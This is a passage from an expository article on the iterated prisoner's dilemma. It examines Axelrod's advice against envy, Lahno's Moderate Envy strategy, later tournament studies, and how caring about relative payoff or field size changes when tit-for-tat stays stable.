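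Cooperating more often did not by itself bring a higher score. In the same replays, Champion's program cooperated on 95.4 per cent of its moves but averaged 2.791 points a move, while Harrington's cooperated on 80.2 per cent and came fifth, with 2.826. Champion's program often did not retaliate when an opponent defected. After the first 25 moves, it retaliated only if the opponent had cooperated less than 60 per cent of the time, and even then not always.

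The field was unusually favourable to tit-for-tat. Entrants cooperated on 75 per cent of moves on average, and many had designed their programs to get along with it. To test how much the result depended on the field, Knight and colleagues added up to four strategies to the original 63, trying every combination of 209 candidates from Axelrod-Python. Tit-for-tat won 85 per cent of the tournaments with one added strategy, 61 per cent of those with three and 75 per cent of those with four. When they added all 209, Borufsen's program ranked highest among the original entrants, in 16th place.

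They also tested the original field with a 1 per cent chance that a move would be switched to its opposite. The average rate of cooperation fell to 65 per cent. Tit-for-tat cooperated on 70 per cent of its moves and finished behind Borufsen's program, which came tenth. The winner cooperated on 61 per cent.

Other rules that win no matches can outscore tit-for-tat. *Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) describes a tournament that Stewart and Plotkin ran, in which always defect won the most matches but had the lowest average payoff. The highest average payoff went to ZDGTFT-2, which won no matches. Tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes cooperates after a defection, also won none. ZDGTFT-2 is a zero-determinant strategy that makes its own average payoff fall short of 3 points a move by twice as much as its opponent's. If the opponent averages 2.8, ZDGTFT-2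 averages 2.6.

When Knight and colleagues added Stewart and Plotkin's entrants to Axelrod's second tournament, ZDGTFT-2 came first with 2.834 points per move. Borufsen's program followed with 2.825, generous tit-for-tat with 2.819 and tit-for-tat with 2.812. ZDGTFT-2 and generous tit-for-tat can both fall further behind an opponent than tit-for-tat can, but in this field their extra cooperation gained them more points than it lost.

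In a more varied field, a rule that wins no match can also fail to get the highest total. For *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Harper and colleagues ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, with matches of 200 moves. Tit-for-tat never won a match or the tournament. Strategies that Harper and colleagues had trained by computer also took most of the top places in a field of 272 that Knight and colleagues assembled. The leaders in that field cooperated with one another, as tit-for-tat does with cooperative opponents, but they also exploited weaker strategies, which tit-for-tat cannot do.

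## Axelrod's advice against envy, and how it has been tested

In chapter 6 of *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod drew on his tournament results to give four rules for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma: don't be envious, don't be the first to defect, return both cooperation and defection, and don't be too clever. He based the first rule on tit-for-tat, which had the highest total score without outscoring its opponent in any match.

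In *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, Axelrod (2000) later explained that by envy he meant trying to get a higher payoff than the other player, and he regretted not having said so more clearly in the book. A player can be envious in this sense without resenting anyone.

### The habit of comparing scores

Axelrod thought that people bring the aim of outscoring their opponent from zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. To do well in a chess tournament, a player has to beat most opponents. Chess players also gain by hiding their plans, since anything that makes the opponent play worse helps them. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player needs the opponent's cooperation to score well, and an opponent who cannot make sense of the player's moves has little reason to cooperate.

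Axelrod often had pairs of students in his classes play the game for several dozen moves. He told them to imagine that each point was worth a dollar and to collect as many dollars as they could, without caring whether they scored a little better or a little worse than the other player. These instructions, he wrote, "simply do not work". The students looked for a way to judge how well they were doing, and the other player's score was readily available. Sooner or later one student defected to get ahead, or just to see what would happen. The other then defected to avoid falling behind, and the match deteriorated. When the players noticed how little they were earning, one would try to restore cooperation, but the other could not tell whether this was a trick.

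The payoffs make such a quarrel hard to end, because a player can close a gap only by defecting while the other cooperates. Suppose one student defects alone and leads 5 to 0. If the leader then cooperates while the other student defects, the score is 5 to 5, and each has 1 point less than two moves of joint cooperation would have earned. If both defect, each gets 1 point and the gap is still 5. Over 30 more moves, joint cooperation would earn each of them 90 points and joint defection 30, and the gap would be 5 points either way.

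The sociologist James Coleman also judged himself by his lead when he played against a program that was in fact tit-for-tat. With Axelrod's payoffs, a lead over tit-for-tat is always 5 points or nothing, and it depends only on the last move. In a match of 200 moves, a player who defects throughout beats tit-for-tat 204 to 199, and one who cooperates until the last move and then defects beats it 602 to 597. Both win by 5 points, but the second player scores almost three times as many points as the first.

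### Do people give up points to get ahead?

The classroom story is an anecdote, since Axelrod reported no numbers and had no comparison group of students who could not see each other's scores. The story also leaves the students' motives unclear. A student who defects against a cooperator earns 5 points instead of 3, so even someone who cares only about "dollars" has a reason to defect.

In the 1960s, the psychologists Charles McClintock and Steven McNeel studied this motive with a "maximizing difference" game, in which defecting never earns a player more points than cooperating.

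| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 0, 0 |

Defecting earns 5 points instead of 6 against a cooperator, and either choice earns nothing against a defector. Defecting improves the player's margin over the other player by 5 points in both cases, from 0 to +5 against a cooperator and from −5 to 0 against a defector. McClintock and McNeel found that players often defected, even though it never raised their own score.

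This supports Axelrod's claim that some people will give up some of their own payoff to get ahead, and it rules out the simplest alternative explanation. It does not show how much of the defection in his classes came from rivalry, because his students also stood to gain points. A defection in this game also doesn't show whether the player wanted to get ahead or feared falling behind, since defecting serves both purposes.

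### A better yardstick

Axelrod advised players to measure their success by asking whether someone else in their position could have done better with the same opponent. In his notation, V(A|B) is the score that strategy A can expect against strategy B. According to Axelrod, players commonly make the mistake of comparing V(A|B) with V(B|A), the opponent's score. He recommended comparing it instead with V(A'|B), the score that another strategy, A', would have earned against B.

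The two comparisons can give opposite verdicts. The scores below are for matches with w = 0.9.

| Player | Opponent | Player's score | Opponent's score | Best possible score against this opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Tit-for-tat | 14 | 9 | 30 |
| Alternate, defecting first | Tit-for-tat | 26.3 | 23.7 | 30 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always defect | 9 | 14 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 50 |

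When always defect plays tit-for-tat, it finishes 5 points ahead but earns 16 fewer than it could have. Tit-for-tat finishes 5 points behind, but no strategy could have earned more than 1 point more against always defect. In the last match the players tie, but tit-for-tat does badly by Axelrod's own standard, because a player who defected throughout would have earned 50 points from the same opponent.

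In Axelrod's first tournament, Tideman and Chieruzzi's program beat Graaskamp's but earned far less from that match than tit-for-tat did from tying with Graaskamp's. Tit-for-tat lost to RANDOM by only a point, but it scored about 160 points less than a program that always defected would have averaged against RANDOM. Cooperating with RANDOM did not make it cooperate more.

A player can't choose the best reply to each opponent because it doesn't know the opponent's strategy at the start. To find out whether an opponent will tolerate defection, the player has to defect against it, and this can lose many points, as it did for Harrington's program against Pinkley's. Axelrod therefore defined the overall goal as the highest average of V(A|B) over all the opponents a player will meet.

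His yardstick is also harder to use than the one it replaces. Players can see V(B|A) on the scoreboard, but V(A'|B) comes from a match they did not play. Coleman could have estimated it by asking what other people had scored against the same program, but Axelrod's students could not because each had a different opponent.

Axelrod illustrated the advice with politics and business. Members of the United States Congress can help one another without endangering their own seats, because the main threat to a legislator is a challenger in the home district. A colleague's success can even be useful, since colleagues may help a legislator in electoral trouble who has cooperated with them in the past. A company that buys from a supplier should expect the supplier to make a profit. If the buyer tries to cut into that profit by paying late, the supplier may deliver more slowly, check quality less carefully,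 offer less generous discounts or pass on market news later. The buyer should ask whether another way of buying would work better, rather than worry about the supplier's profit.

In these examples, the legislators' and companies' rivals are outside the relationship. The advice is less obviously right for two companies that sell to the same customers, or for two legislators who want the same post. Axelrod allowed one exception, for a player whose goal is to destroy the other. He thought that goal was usually impossible, or likely to lead to a conflict so damaging that pursuing it would be very dangerous. In a note, he also acknowledged that players in some settings seek relative gain, which makes the game zero-sum and no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

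### Refusing to fall behind

Bernd Lahno's reply to Axelrod, *In Defense of Moderate Envy* (2000), argued that envy can help people cooperate. According to Axelrod's summary, Lahno had two other meanings of envy in mind, a disposition to avoid getting less than the other player and a narrower disposition to stop people from getting ahead by unfair means. Neither requires a player to try to score more than the other.

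Axelrod largely agreed. He accepted that one could call tit-for-tat moderately envious, because it answers each defection with one of its own and so never lets the opponent get far ahead. He also quoted the economist Robert Frank, who regards envy as a commitment device because someone known to resent one-sided bargains will turn them down even when this leaves them worse off, which makes other people less likely to propose them. Such a person may behave irrationally in a single case and still gain from being a tough bargainer.

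Lahno proposed a strategy that Axelrod calls Moderate Envy. It defects whenever the opponent has defected more often than it has, which is exactly when its score is lower than the opponent's. If neither player makes mistakes, it plays the same moves as tit-for-tat, which is behind only when the opponent has just defected.

Mistakes reveal the difference. In the table below, the first player in each pair defects by accident on move 2.

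| Move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, first player | C | D | C | D | C | D |
| Tit-for-tat, second player | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| Moderate Envy, first player | C | D | C | C | C | C |
| Moderate Envy, second player | C | C | D | C | C | C |

In the tit-for-tat pair, the second player's defection on move 3 levels the scores, but the first player copies it on move 4 and the two keep taking turns defecting. Two Moderate Envy players stop defecting once the scores are level. *In Defense of Moderate Envy* criticises tit-for-tat for showing envy inconsistently, and in this example the first player retaliates on move 4 although it is not behind.

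Lahno also compared the strategies by a stricter standard, subgame perfection. A pair of strategies meets it if neither player could gain by departing from their strategy at any point in the match, including after moves that only a mistake could produce. Tit-for-tat fails this test. With w = 0.9, the second player would earn 26.3 points from move 3 onwards by retaliating as tit-for-tat requires, but 30 by ignoring the mistaken defection and cooperating.

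In this situation, two Moderate Envy players would each do better by following their rule. The second player earns 5 + 0.9 × 30 = 32 points by retaliating on move 3, and 31.8 by waiting a move first. The first player earns 27 points, all after move 3, by accepting the punishment, and 25.3 by defecting once more first. *In Defense of Moderate Envy* claims that Lahno's two variants of tit-for-tat are subgame perfect, or close to it, for suitable payoffs and discount parameters.

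This remedy works only when both players agree on what happened. If a Moderate Envy player misreads a cooperative move as a defection, its count is wrong by one for the rest of the match. It retaliates, the opponent retaliates in turn, and the two begin to alternate just as two tit-for-tat players would. Further misreadings can make each player count itself as behind, so that both defect on every move. Lahno's other variant, Sophisticated Envy, tries to escape this by cooperating when the opponent is far ahead. Axelrod said that its performance against a wide variety of strategies "remains to be seen".

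Lahno's reply therefore narrows Axelrod's advice to a warning against trying to get ahead. Others have a reason to exploit a player who never minds being behind, and Axelrod's own third rule is to return defections.

### Are winning programs envious?

Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, tested Axelrod's rules on a much larger set of programs, 195 strategies from Axelrod-Python, and advised players to be "a little bit envious". In each of about 11,400 trials, they drew between 3 and 195 strategies at random, chose a match length of up to 200 moves and ran four tournaments with the same entrants: a standard round robin, one with noise (a chance that each move would be flipped), one in which each match could end after any move, and one with both noise and an uncertain end.

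Their main analysis covers only noise levels and ending chances of up to 10 per cent, which leaves about 1,150 noisy tournaments, about 1,130 with an uncertain end and 117 with both. Like Axelrod, they ranked programs by average score rather than matches won, but no program played a copy of itself. To compare fields of different sizes, they gave the winner of each tournament a rank of 0 and the last program a rank of 1, and spaced the others evenly in between.

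Tit-for-tat did only moderately well. In an earlier analysis of the same data, Glynatsi and Knight (2020) found that its median rank in standard tournaments was 0.34, so about a third of the field typically finished ahead of it. Ten of the 15 programs with the best median ranks in these tournaments were computer-trained strategies from *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, and the best of them had a median rank of 0.007.

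### What the study counted as envy

Glynatsi and colleagues inferred envy from a program's moves. Their main measure is the program's distance from the nearest zero-determinant strategy, which they chose because many such strategies try to earn a higher average payoff than their opponents. A program at distance 0 plays exactly like a zero-determinant strategy, and they interpret a distance of 1 as no extortionate behaviour. They also looked at how often a program cooperates after a move on which it defected alone and so gained 5 points on its opponent. A program that then defects again is more envious by this measure than one that goes back to cooperating.

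The two measures give opposite results for tit-for-tat. Ueda proved that tit-for-tat is a zero-determinant strategy, so its distance should be 0, as low as an extortionate strategy's. But the other measure puts it among the least envious programs, because it copies the opponent's cooperation and so always cooperates after a round in which it alone defected. A strategy can therefore have a small distance without ever seeking a lead, and ZDGTFT-2 even accepts a lower average score than its opponent.

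The next table gives the study's results for both measures. Each correlation compares the programs' order on one measure with their order by rank, and would be 1 if the two orders were the same and 0 if they were unrelated. Since a high rank number means a poor result, positive values mean that programs further from zero-determinant play, or more willing to cooperate after defecting alone, tended to do worse. The regression coefficients estimate how much the rank changes when a measure goes from 0 to 1 with the other traits in the model held constant.

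| Tournament | Distance: correlation | Distance: coefficient | Cooperation after defecting alone: correlation | Cooperation after defecting alone: coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Noisy | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Uncertain end | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Noisy, uncertain end | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.19 |

The effect is moderate. In a standard tournament with 101 entrants, a program whose distance is 0.1 higher tends to finish between two and three places lower. Programs that kept cooperating after joint cooperation also ranked better in standard tournaments, and the correlation of −0.50 is about as strong as the one between distance and rank. Programs that cooperated more often than the field did better there too, so the successful programs were not generally hostile.

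The results for distance are in the same direction in all four types of tournament, but those for the winners are more mixed. In tournaments without noise, some winners were slightly envious by the second measure and others very envious. In noisy tournaments, the winners were not very envious by that measure, although distance mattered most there in the regression.

Winners also often forgave about half of their opponents' lone defections by cooperating on the next move, which tit-for-tat never does. However, some winners in the noise-free tournaments almost never forgave. A program that forgives half of its opponent's lone defections is not envious in Lahno's sense, since it repeatedly allows the opponent to stay ahead.

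In very short matches, the link between distance and rank disappears or reverses. Glynatsi and Knight included tournaments in which the chance of ending after each move ranged from 0 to 1. In half of them, matches averaged two moves or fewer. The correlation between distance and rank fell to −0.16, so programs closer to zero-determinant play did slightly worse. Winners cooperated on less than 10 per cent of their moves, and always defect had a median rank of 0.014. Most of these matches were too short for cooperation to be worthwhile, since Axelrod's threshold of 2/3 for w means that the chance of ending can be at most one in three. Axelrod had made the same exception, advising players to defect right away if they were unlikely to meet the other player again.

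### Contradiction or refinement?

The programs differ in many ways at once, and Glynatsi and colleagues did not vary one trait while keeping the others fixed. Each program entered more than 5,000 standard tournaments on average, so the analysis uses about a million results but only 195 programs. The computer-trained programs are closely related, and their makers trained them against many of the strategies they met in these tournaments. The winners' traits may therefore partly reflect how one research team trained its programs. The regressions account for between 37 and 54 per cent of the variation in rank.

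Even if closeness to zero-determinant play does help, the results do not show that trying to beat every opponent is a good approach. Zero-determinant strategies themselves did not reach the top ranks. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that these strategies failed because they try to exploit everyone and cannot return to joint cooperation when they meet a strong opponent. In the study that introduced the trained programs, those programs cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones. Glynatsi and colleagues did not record individual matches in their own tournaments, so they could only suggest that the same behavior explains their winners' success.

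Selective exploitation fits Axelrod's yardstick well. A program that defects against an opponent who never retaliates earns 5 points a move instead of 3, so a player who cares only about V(A|B) would do the same. The program also builds up a large lead as a by-product of earning more points. A measure based on the program's moves cannot separate a wish for more points from a wish to finish ahead. For the same reason, the study does not support giving up points to increase the margin, as people did in McClintock and McNeel's game.

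The results conflict more directly with Axelrod's other rules. He had warned against cleverness because the complicated programs in his tournaments misjudged their opponents and ended up in long runs of joint defection, but the trained programs are complicated and did very well. He had also urged players not to defect first, but the 2024 study limits that advice to long matches or matches without noise. Even unforgiving programs did well when matches were short. Permanent retaliation came 52nd in Axelrod's second tournament, the worst of the 39 nice programs by his count. In the later tournaments with an uncertain end, about half of which averaged fewer than 20 moves per match, it had a median rank of 0.07.

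The study also found that the winner in most types of tournament cooperated about as often as the average entrant, and Glynatsi and colleagues advise players to adapt to the field in this way. This helps to explain tit-for-tat's early success. Tit-for-tat comes close to the average without any calculation because it copies each opponent, and it rarely cooperates with someone who is defecting, at least when there is no noise.

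Axelrod had another argument against exploiting weak opponents. He simulated additional rounds of his second tournament in which each program's share of the field grew or shrank in proportion to its success. Harrington's program got much of its score from low-ranking programs, so its results declined as these became rarer, and it eventually died out. Tit-for-tat did better than any other program in the simulated rounds because it scored well with the programs that survived. Glynatsi and colleagues studied only single tournaments and left changing populations to later work, so their winners may have depended on weak opponents that would not last.

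## What happens when the aim is to outscore the other player

Axelrod's advice not to be envious is for players who want a high score. If a player wants only to finish ahead, what matters on each move is the difference between the two players' points.

| Player's margin on one move | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 0 | −5 |
| **Player defects** | +5 | 0 |

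Defecting improves a player's margin over the opponent by 5 points whatever the opponent does, from 0 to +5 against a cooperator and from −5 to 0 against a defector. In the ordinary game, it gains only 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Joint cooperation and joint defection both give a margin of 0, so two players who defect are no worse off than two who cooperate. The game is therefore no longer a prisoner's dilemma, which requires the payoff for joint cooperation (R) to be greater than the payoff for joint defection (P).

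Game theorists call a game in which each player's payoff is their lead over the other the relative payoff game. According to *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (2010), the relative payoff game of any symmetric two-player game is zero-sum, since any margin one player gains, the other loses. R and P cancel out, leaving only the gap between T and S. That gap is the same in Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma and in the game McClintock and McNeel used, where defecting never earns more points than cooperating, so a player who cares only about the margin has no reason to play the two differently.

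### Why repetition does not bring cooperation back

In the ordinary repeated game, a player who defects against tit-for-tat risks earning 1 point a move instead of 3. When only the margin counts, that risk doesn't matter, because mutual defection and mutual cooperation both add 0 to the margin. The opponent can still take back a lead by defecting while the player cooperates, but a player who always defects keeps any lead.

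If two players care only about the margin between their scores, and each is using a best reply to the other's strategy, both will defect on every move. A player who always defects can't finish behind, so neither player's margin can be below 0. One margin is the negative of the other, so both are 0. If one player's strategy would at some point cooperate with an opponent who had defected on every move, the other player could get a positive margin by always defecting, and so would not be using a best reply. Each strategy must therefore defect on the first move and keep defecting for as long as the opponent does, so both players defect to the end.

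This argument holds for any discount parameter w, however likely the players are to meet again. Axelrod reached a similar conclusion in his note on relative gain, where he called always defect the only dominant strategy for any w.

A player who always defects can never fall behind, and two players who both care only about the margin will defect throughout. But always defect is not dominant in the repeated game, because it does not get the largest margin against every opponent. With w = 0.9, it finishes 9.5 points ahead of tit-for-two-tats, while a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating, starting with defection, never triggers its retaliation and finishes 26.3 points ahead.

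### Caring about both points and the margin

A player can also care about both its own score and its margin over the opponent. Suppose it values its own points minus λ times the opponent's. At λ = 0 it cares only about its own score, and at λ = 1 it cares only about the margin. At λ = 0.5, a gain of 2 points for the opponent is as bad for the player as losing 1 point.

Axelrod's payoffs then become T = 5, R = 3 − 3λ, P = 1 − λ and S = −5λ. For every λ below 1, they still meet both conditions for a prisoner's dilemma, so Axelrod's stability condition for tit-for-tat still applies. Substituting the new payoffs into its two ratios gives (2 + 3λ)/(4 + λ) and (2 + 3λ)/(3 + 2λ). The second is larger whenever λ is below 1, so w must be at least (2 + 3λ)/(3 + 2λ) for tit-for-tat to be stable.

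| λ | T | R | P | S | Smallest w at which tit-for-tat is stable | Average match length at that w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 3 moves |
| 0.25 | 5 | 2.25 | 0.75 | −1.25 | 0.79 | 4.7 moves |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 0.875 | 8 moves |
| 0.75 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −3.75 | 0.94 | 18 moves |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 1 | no finite length |

The threshold comes from comparing the gain from one defection with the loss on the next move. A player who defects against tit-for-tat instead of cooperating gains 2 + 3λ. To restore cooperation, the player must then cooperate while tit-for-tat defects, which loses 3 + 2λ. Increasing λ raises the gain by more than the loss. At λ = 1 the two are equal, and since the loss comes a move later, defecting is better for any w below 1.

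Cooperation can survive in a long enough match unless λ is close to 1. Tit-for-tat remains stable up to λ = 0.58 when w = 0.9, and up to about λ = 0.98 when w = 0.99654, the value in Axelrod's second tournament.

The next table gives the value of three ways of playing against tit-for-tat when w = 0.9. Each entry is the player's discounted points minus λ times tit-for-tat's discounted points.

| λ | Always cooperate | Alternate, defecting first | Always defect |
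|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 26.3 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 14.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.6 | 5 |

As λ rises, the best reply changes from cooperating to alternating between cooperating and defecting, and then, once λ exceeds 0.84, to always defecting. One player with a high λ is enough to end cooperation, even if the other uses tit-for-tat and cares only about points.

Michael Taylor worked out the general form of this result in *The Possibility of Cooperation* (1987), a revised edition of his *Anarchy and Cooperation* (1976). He was criticising the argument that people need a state because they cannot cooperate without one. He took Thomas Hobbes, its best-known advocate, to assume that people seek superiority over one another, so he studied "Games of Difference", in which each player values a mixture of its own payoff and its lead. His weight runs the other way, with 1 meaning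 pure self-interest and 0 meaning caring only about the lead, a case he called the Pure Difference Game.

Taylor proved that a prisoner's dilemma remains one after this change unless the players care only about the lead. The dilemma becomes "more severe", in his words, because the gain from defecting against a cooperator grows. With Axelrod's payoffs, his two conditions for lasting cooperation reduce to the two ratios above. People who partly want to be superior can therefore still cooperate without a state, but they need to value the future more than self-interested people do.

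Caring about the lead can also turn another game into a prisoner's dilemma, as Taylor showed for chicken. Suppose that two drivers get 3 points each if both swerve and 0 each if they crash, and that one who goes straight while the other swerves gets 4 to the other's 1. A self-interested driver who expects the other to go straight will swerve, since 1 point is better than 0. At λ = 0.5, swerving is worth 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1 and crashing is worth 0, so the driver prefers to crash. Going straight is then better whatever the other driver does, although both drivers would still rather both swerve than crash. With these payoffs, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma once λ exceeds 1/4.

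The size of the payoffs matters too. In Anatol Rapoport and Chammah's game with payoffs of 50, 1, −1 and −50, tit-for-tat is stable among self-interested players only if matches average at least 25.5 moves. At λ = 0.5 they must average at least 75.5. Rapoport and colleagues report that people cooperated on 26.8 per cent of choices in this game, the lowest rate in the seven games that Rapoport and Chammah tried. The temptation to defect is large enough to explain this without rivalry.

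The same approach helps to interpret McClintock and McNeel's experiment. In their game, a player who defects against a cooperator gives up 1 point to deny the other player 6, which is worthwhile if λ is above 1/6. Against a defector, any λ above 0 is enough. Frequent defection in that game therefore shows that people put some weight on the other player's score, but the weight could be small. In Axelrod's game, a λ of 1/6 raises the required w only from 0.67 to 0.75.

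### Ranking the first tournament by margins and by wins

In *Nice Guys Finish Last—Sometimes*, Behr (1981) judged the entrants in Axelrod's first tournament by how consistently they outscored their opponents and by their average margin of victory. The rules that did best on both measures usually cooperated until provoked, but occasionally took advantage of cooperative opponents. Joss's program, which occasionally defected without provocation, closely fits that description.

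The table below uses Axelrod's published scores. It treats each pairing's average over five runs as a single match and leaves out matches between a program and its copy. The football column gives 3 points for a win and 1 for a draw, as in the English Premier League.

| Place by points | Entry | Matches won (of 14) | Football points | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tit-for-tat | 0 | 7 | −2.1 |
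| 2 | Tideman and Chieruzzi | 11 | 34 | +50.2 |
| 3 | Nydegger | 1 | 8 | −30.4 |
| 4 | Grofman | 5 | 20 | +25.6 |
| 5 | Shubik | 3 | 15 | +32.3 |
| 6 | Stein and Amnon Rapoport | 10 | 31 | +57.6 |
| 7 | Friedman | 5 | 22 | +61.9 |
| 8 | Davis | 4 | 17 | +50.4 |
| 9 | Graaskamp | 4 | 14 | +50.0 |
| 10 | Downing | 6 | 19 | +52.1 |
| 11 | Feld | 12 | 38 | +42.6 |
| 12 | Joss | 12 | 38 | +18.3 |
| 13 | Tullock | 6 | 18 | +9.1 |
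| 14 | Name withheld | 3 | 9 | −152.3 |
| 15 | RANDOM | 1 | 3 | −265.2 |

Under football rules, Feld's program would have tied with Joss's on points and won the tournament on total margin, the equivalent of goal difference. Tit-for-tat would have come 14th, ahead of only RANDOM. It would have done better under chess scoring, which gives half a point for a draw, because half of its matches were draws, but it would still have tied for 12th with Nydegger's program.

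Ranking by average margin gives yet another order, with Friedman's program first and tit-for-tat 12th. Friedman's program does not fit Behr's description, because it never defected first and so never took advantage of a steady cooperator. Of its total margin of 866 points, 846 came from RANDOM and the anonymous entry. Each of them provoked it into defecting for the rest of the match, then kept cooperating occasionally. Stein and Amnon Rapoport's program, second on this measure, gained 782 of its 806 points from the same two opponents. A ranking by average margin therefore depends mostly on how heavily an entrant beat the two weakest programs, while a ranking by wins counts a 1-point victory the same as a 490-point one.

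Rapoport and colleagues found a correlation of −0.10 between the programs' ranks by points and by wins, but the win counts they used differ from the table's for five entrants. The table's counts give −0.17. With only 15 programs, neither correlation can be distinguished from zero. The correlation between ranks by points and by average margin is +0.26.

High scores and match wins also diverged in larger and later tournaments. Rapoport and colleagues calculated a correlation of −0.45 between matches won and points scored in a 2004 tournament of 223 programs, so programs that won more matches tended to score fewer points. The correlation is statistically significant, but random errors sometimes changed the players' moves, and the 223 results are not fully independent because many competitors entered several programs. In Stewart and Plotkin's tournament, according to Axelrod-Python's *Overview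 of past Tournaments*, generous tit-for-tat came second by average score and 18th by wins, and win-stay, lose-shift came seventh by score and 13th by wins. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 points and switches after earning 0 or 1.

Even when total points decide the tournament, small margins over opponents can matter, because if everyone cooperates, joint scores are nearly equal and the margins decide the ranking. Among the eight nice programs alone, Axelrod's scores put Stein and Amnon Rapoport's first with 4,198 points and Tideman and Chieruzzi's second with 4,197. Tit-for-tat ties with four others on 4,190. The two leaders are the programs that defected at the very end of their matches.

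Rapoport and colleagues tested this in a two-stage format that still counted points. They divided the 15 entrants into three groups of five in every possible way, and sent the winner of each group to a three-way final. Tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other program, 42.1 per cent of the time, but won only 11.0 per cent of the tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30.0 per cent, and Stein and Amnon Rapoport's won 24.8 per cent. Tit-for-tat got through the group stage because of its large gains over uncooperative programs, but its finals were usually against other nice programs, where a few points decided the result.

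### Should wins have decided the tournament?

Rapoport and colleagues called Axelrod's way of choosing a winner odd, because nobody ranks chess players by the pieces they capture. They argued that other criteria are "equally reasonable" and that he never justified his own. They also thought that most entrants had built their programs to win matches, regardless of the rules. However, eight of the 14 submitted programs were nice, which counts against this last claim because being nice is a poor way to win matches.

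The comparison with sport is imperfect because the points in a prisoner's dilemma stand for things that people want in themselves, such as profit or a shorter prison sentence, whereas a captured piece is worth nothing to a chess player who loses the game. The Premier League introduced its scoring system to discourage draws, because spectators come to see a contest. But in the prisoner's dilemma, a 600–600 draw is the best result that two players can both have, so a system that discourages draws discourages cooperation.

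A margin also makes sense only if the two players' points are comparable, which Taylor called a strong assumption. Axelrod's theory does not need it. In one of his examples, a journalist gives an official favourable coverage in the hope of further leaks. Each can judge whether the arrangement is worth continuing, but it is hard to say which of them is ahead.

Axelrod answered that "most of life is not zero-sum", and that a player who seeks only relative gain is playing a different game. This is a good reason for ranking his tournament by points, which contestants had been told to maximise. It is less convincing as a description of rivalry, because a player can want both a high score and a lead over the other player. His answer is hardest to defend in his advice to national leaders. He thought "don't be envious" might serve them well, and he gave arms races as an example of a repeated prisoner's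 dilemma, but Taylor feared that the pursuit of superiority was particularly important in relations between states.

They could both be right, depending on how much weight states give to each other's gains and how long they expect to deal with one another. A government that minds its rival's gains half as much as its own losses (λ = 0.5) can still keep an agreement with a rival who reciprocates, if it expects at least eight rounds of dealings on average. If it minds its rival's gains nine-tenths as much (λ = 0.9), it would need to expect at least 48.

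## How the number of rivals changes what relative success requires

Two players who care only about the margin between them have no reason to cooperate. In a tournament, however, an entrant's place depends on how its total compares with the total of every other entrant. Take any two entrants, X and Y, in a round robin without self-play:

X's lead over Y = X's margin in its match with Y + (X's points against everyone else − Y's points against everyone else)

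If there are only two players, whoever scores more in their match wins the tournament. With more players, their scores against everyone else also count. In Axelrod's first tournament, any two entrants shared 13 opponents. Tit-for-tat lost to Tideman and Chieruzzi's program by 5 points but earned 62 more points than that program did against the other 13, so it finished 57 points ahead.

The part in brackets is the comparison Axelrod recommended, between what two strategies earn from the same opponents. In a large field it usually outweighs the margin, so an entrant can finish high in the table without trying to beat anyone. Each point tit-for-tat concedes to an opponent raises that rival's score but doesn't change the scores of the other 13.

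### When a newcomer can outscore a field of tit-for-tat players

Suppose that N players meet in a round robin without self-play. One is a newcomer who uses strategy A, and the other N − 1 are residents who all use strategy B. With V(A|B) again standing for A's score against B, the totals are:

newcomer's total = (N − 1) × V(A|B)

each resident's total = V(B|A) + (N − 2) × V(B|B)

Subtracting one from the other and dividing by N − 1 gives the newcomer's lead per match:

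V(A|B) − V(B|A)/(N − 1) − V(B|B) × (N − 2)/(N − 1)

The newcomer cannot affect the last term, which depends only on how residents play one another. To get the largest lead, it should therefore maximise its own points minus λ times its opponent's, where λ is the weight from the previous section and equals 1/(N − 1). In a large field, a player who cares only about its place in the table should play each opponent as if it cared mostly about its own points.

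Putting this λ into the stability condition for tit-for-tat gives a minimum w of (2N + 1)/(3N − 1), so matches must last at least 3 + 5/(N − 2) moves on average.

| Players (N) | λ | Smallest w at which no newcomer can outscore tit-for-tat residents | Average match length at that w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | no finite length |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 8 moves |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 5.5 moves |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 4.25 moves |
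| 15 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 3.4 moves |
| 63 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 3.1 moves |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.67 | 3 moves |

Most of the change comes from adding the third player. With 15 players, the size of Axelrod's first tournament, the requirement is close to the one for players who care only about their own points.

With w = 0.8, for example, a player who always cooperates with tit-for-tat scores 15 points, and so does tit-for-tat. A newcomer who alternates between defecting and cooperating scores 13.9 and leaves tit-for-tat with 11.1. This is spite, because the newcomer accepts a loss of 1.1 points to impose a larger loss of 3.9 on its rival. In a field of three, the newcomer totals 27.8 points and each tit-for-tat resident 26.1. The newcomer still leads by 41.7 to 41.1 in a field of four, but trails by 55.6 to 56.1 in a field of five. It loses 1.1 points in every match, whereas each resident loses 3.9 in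 only one.

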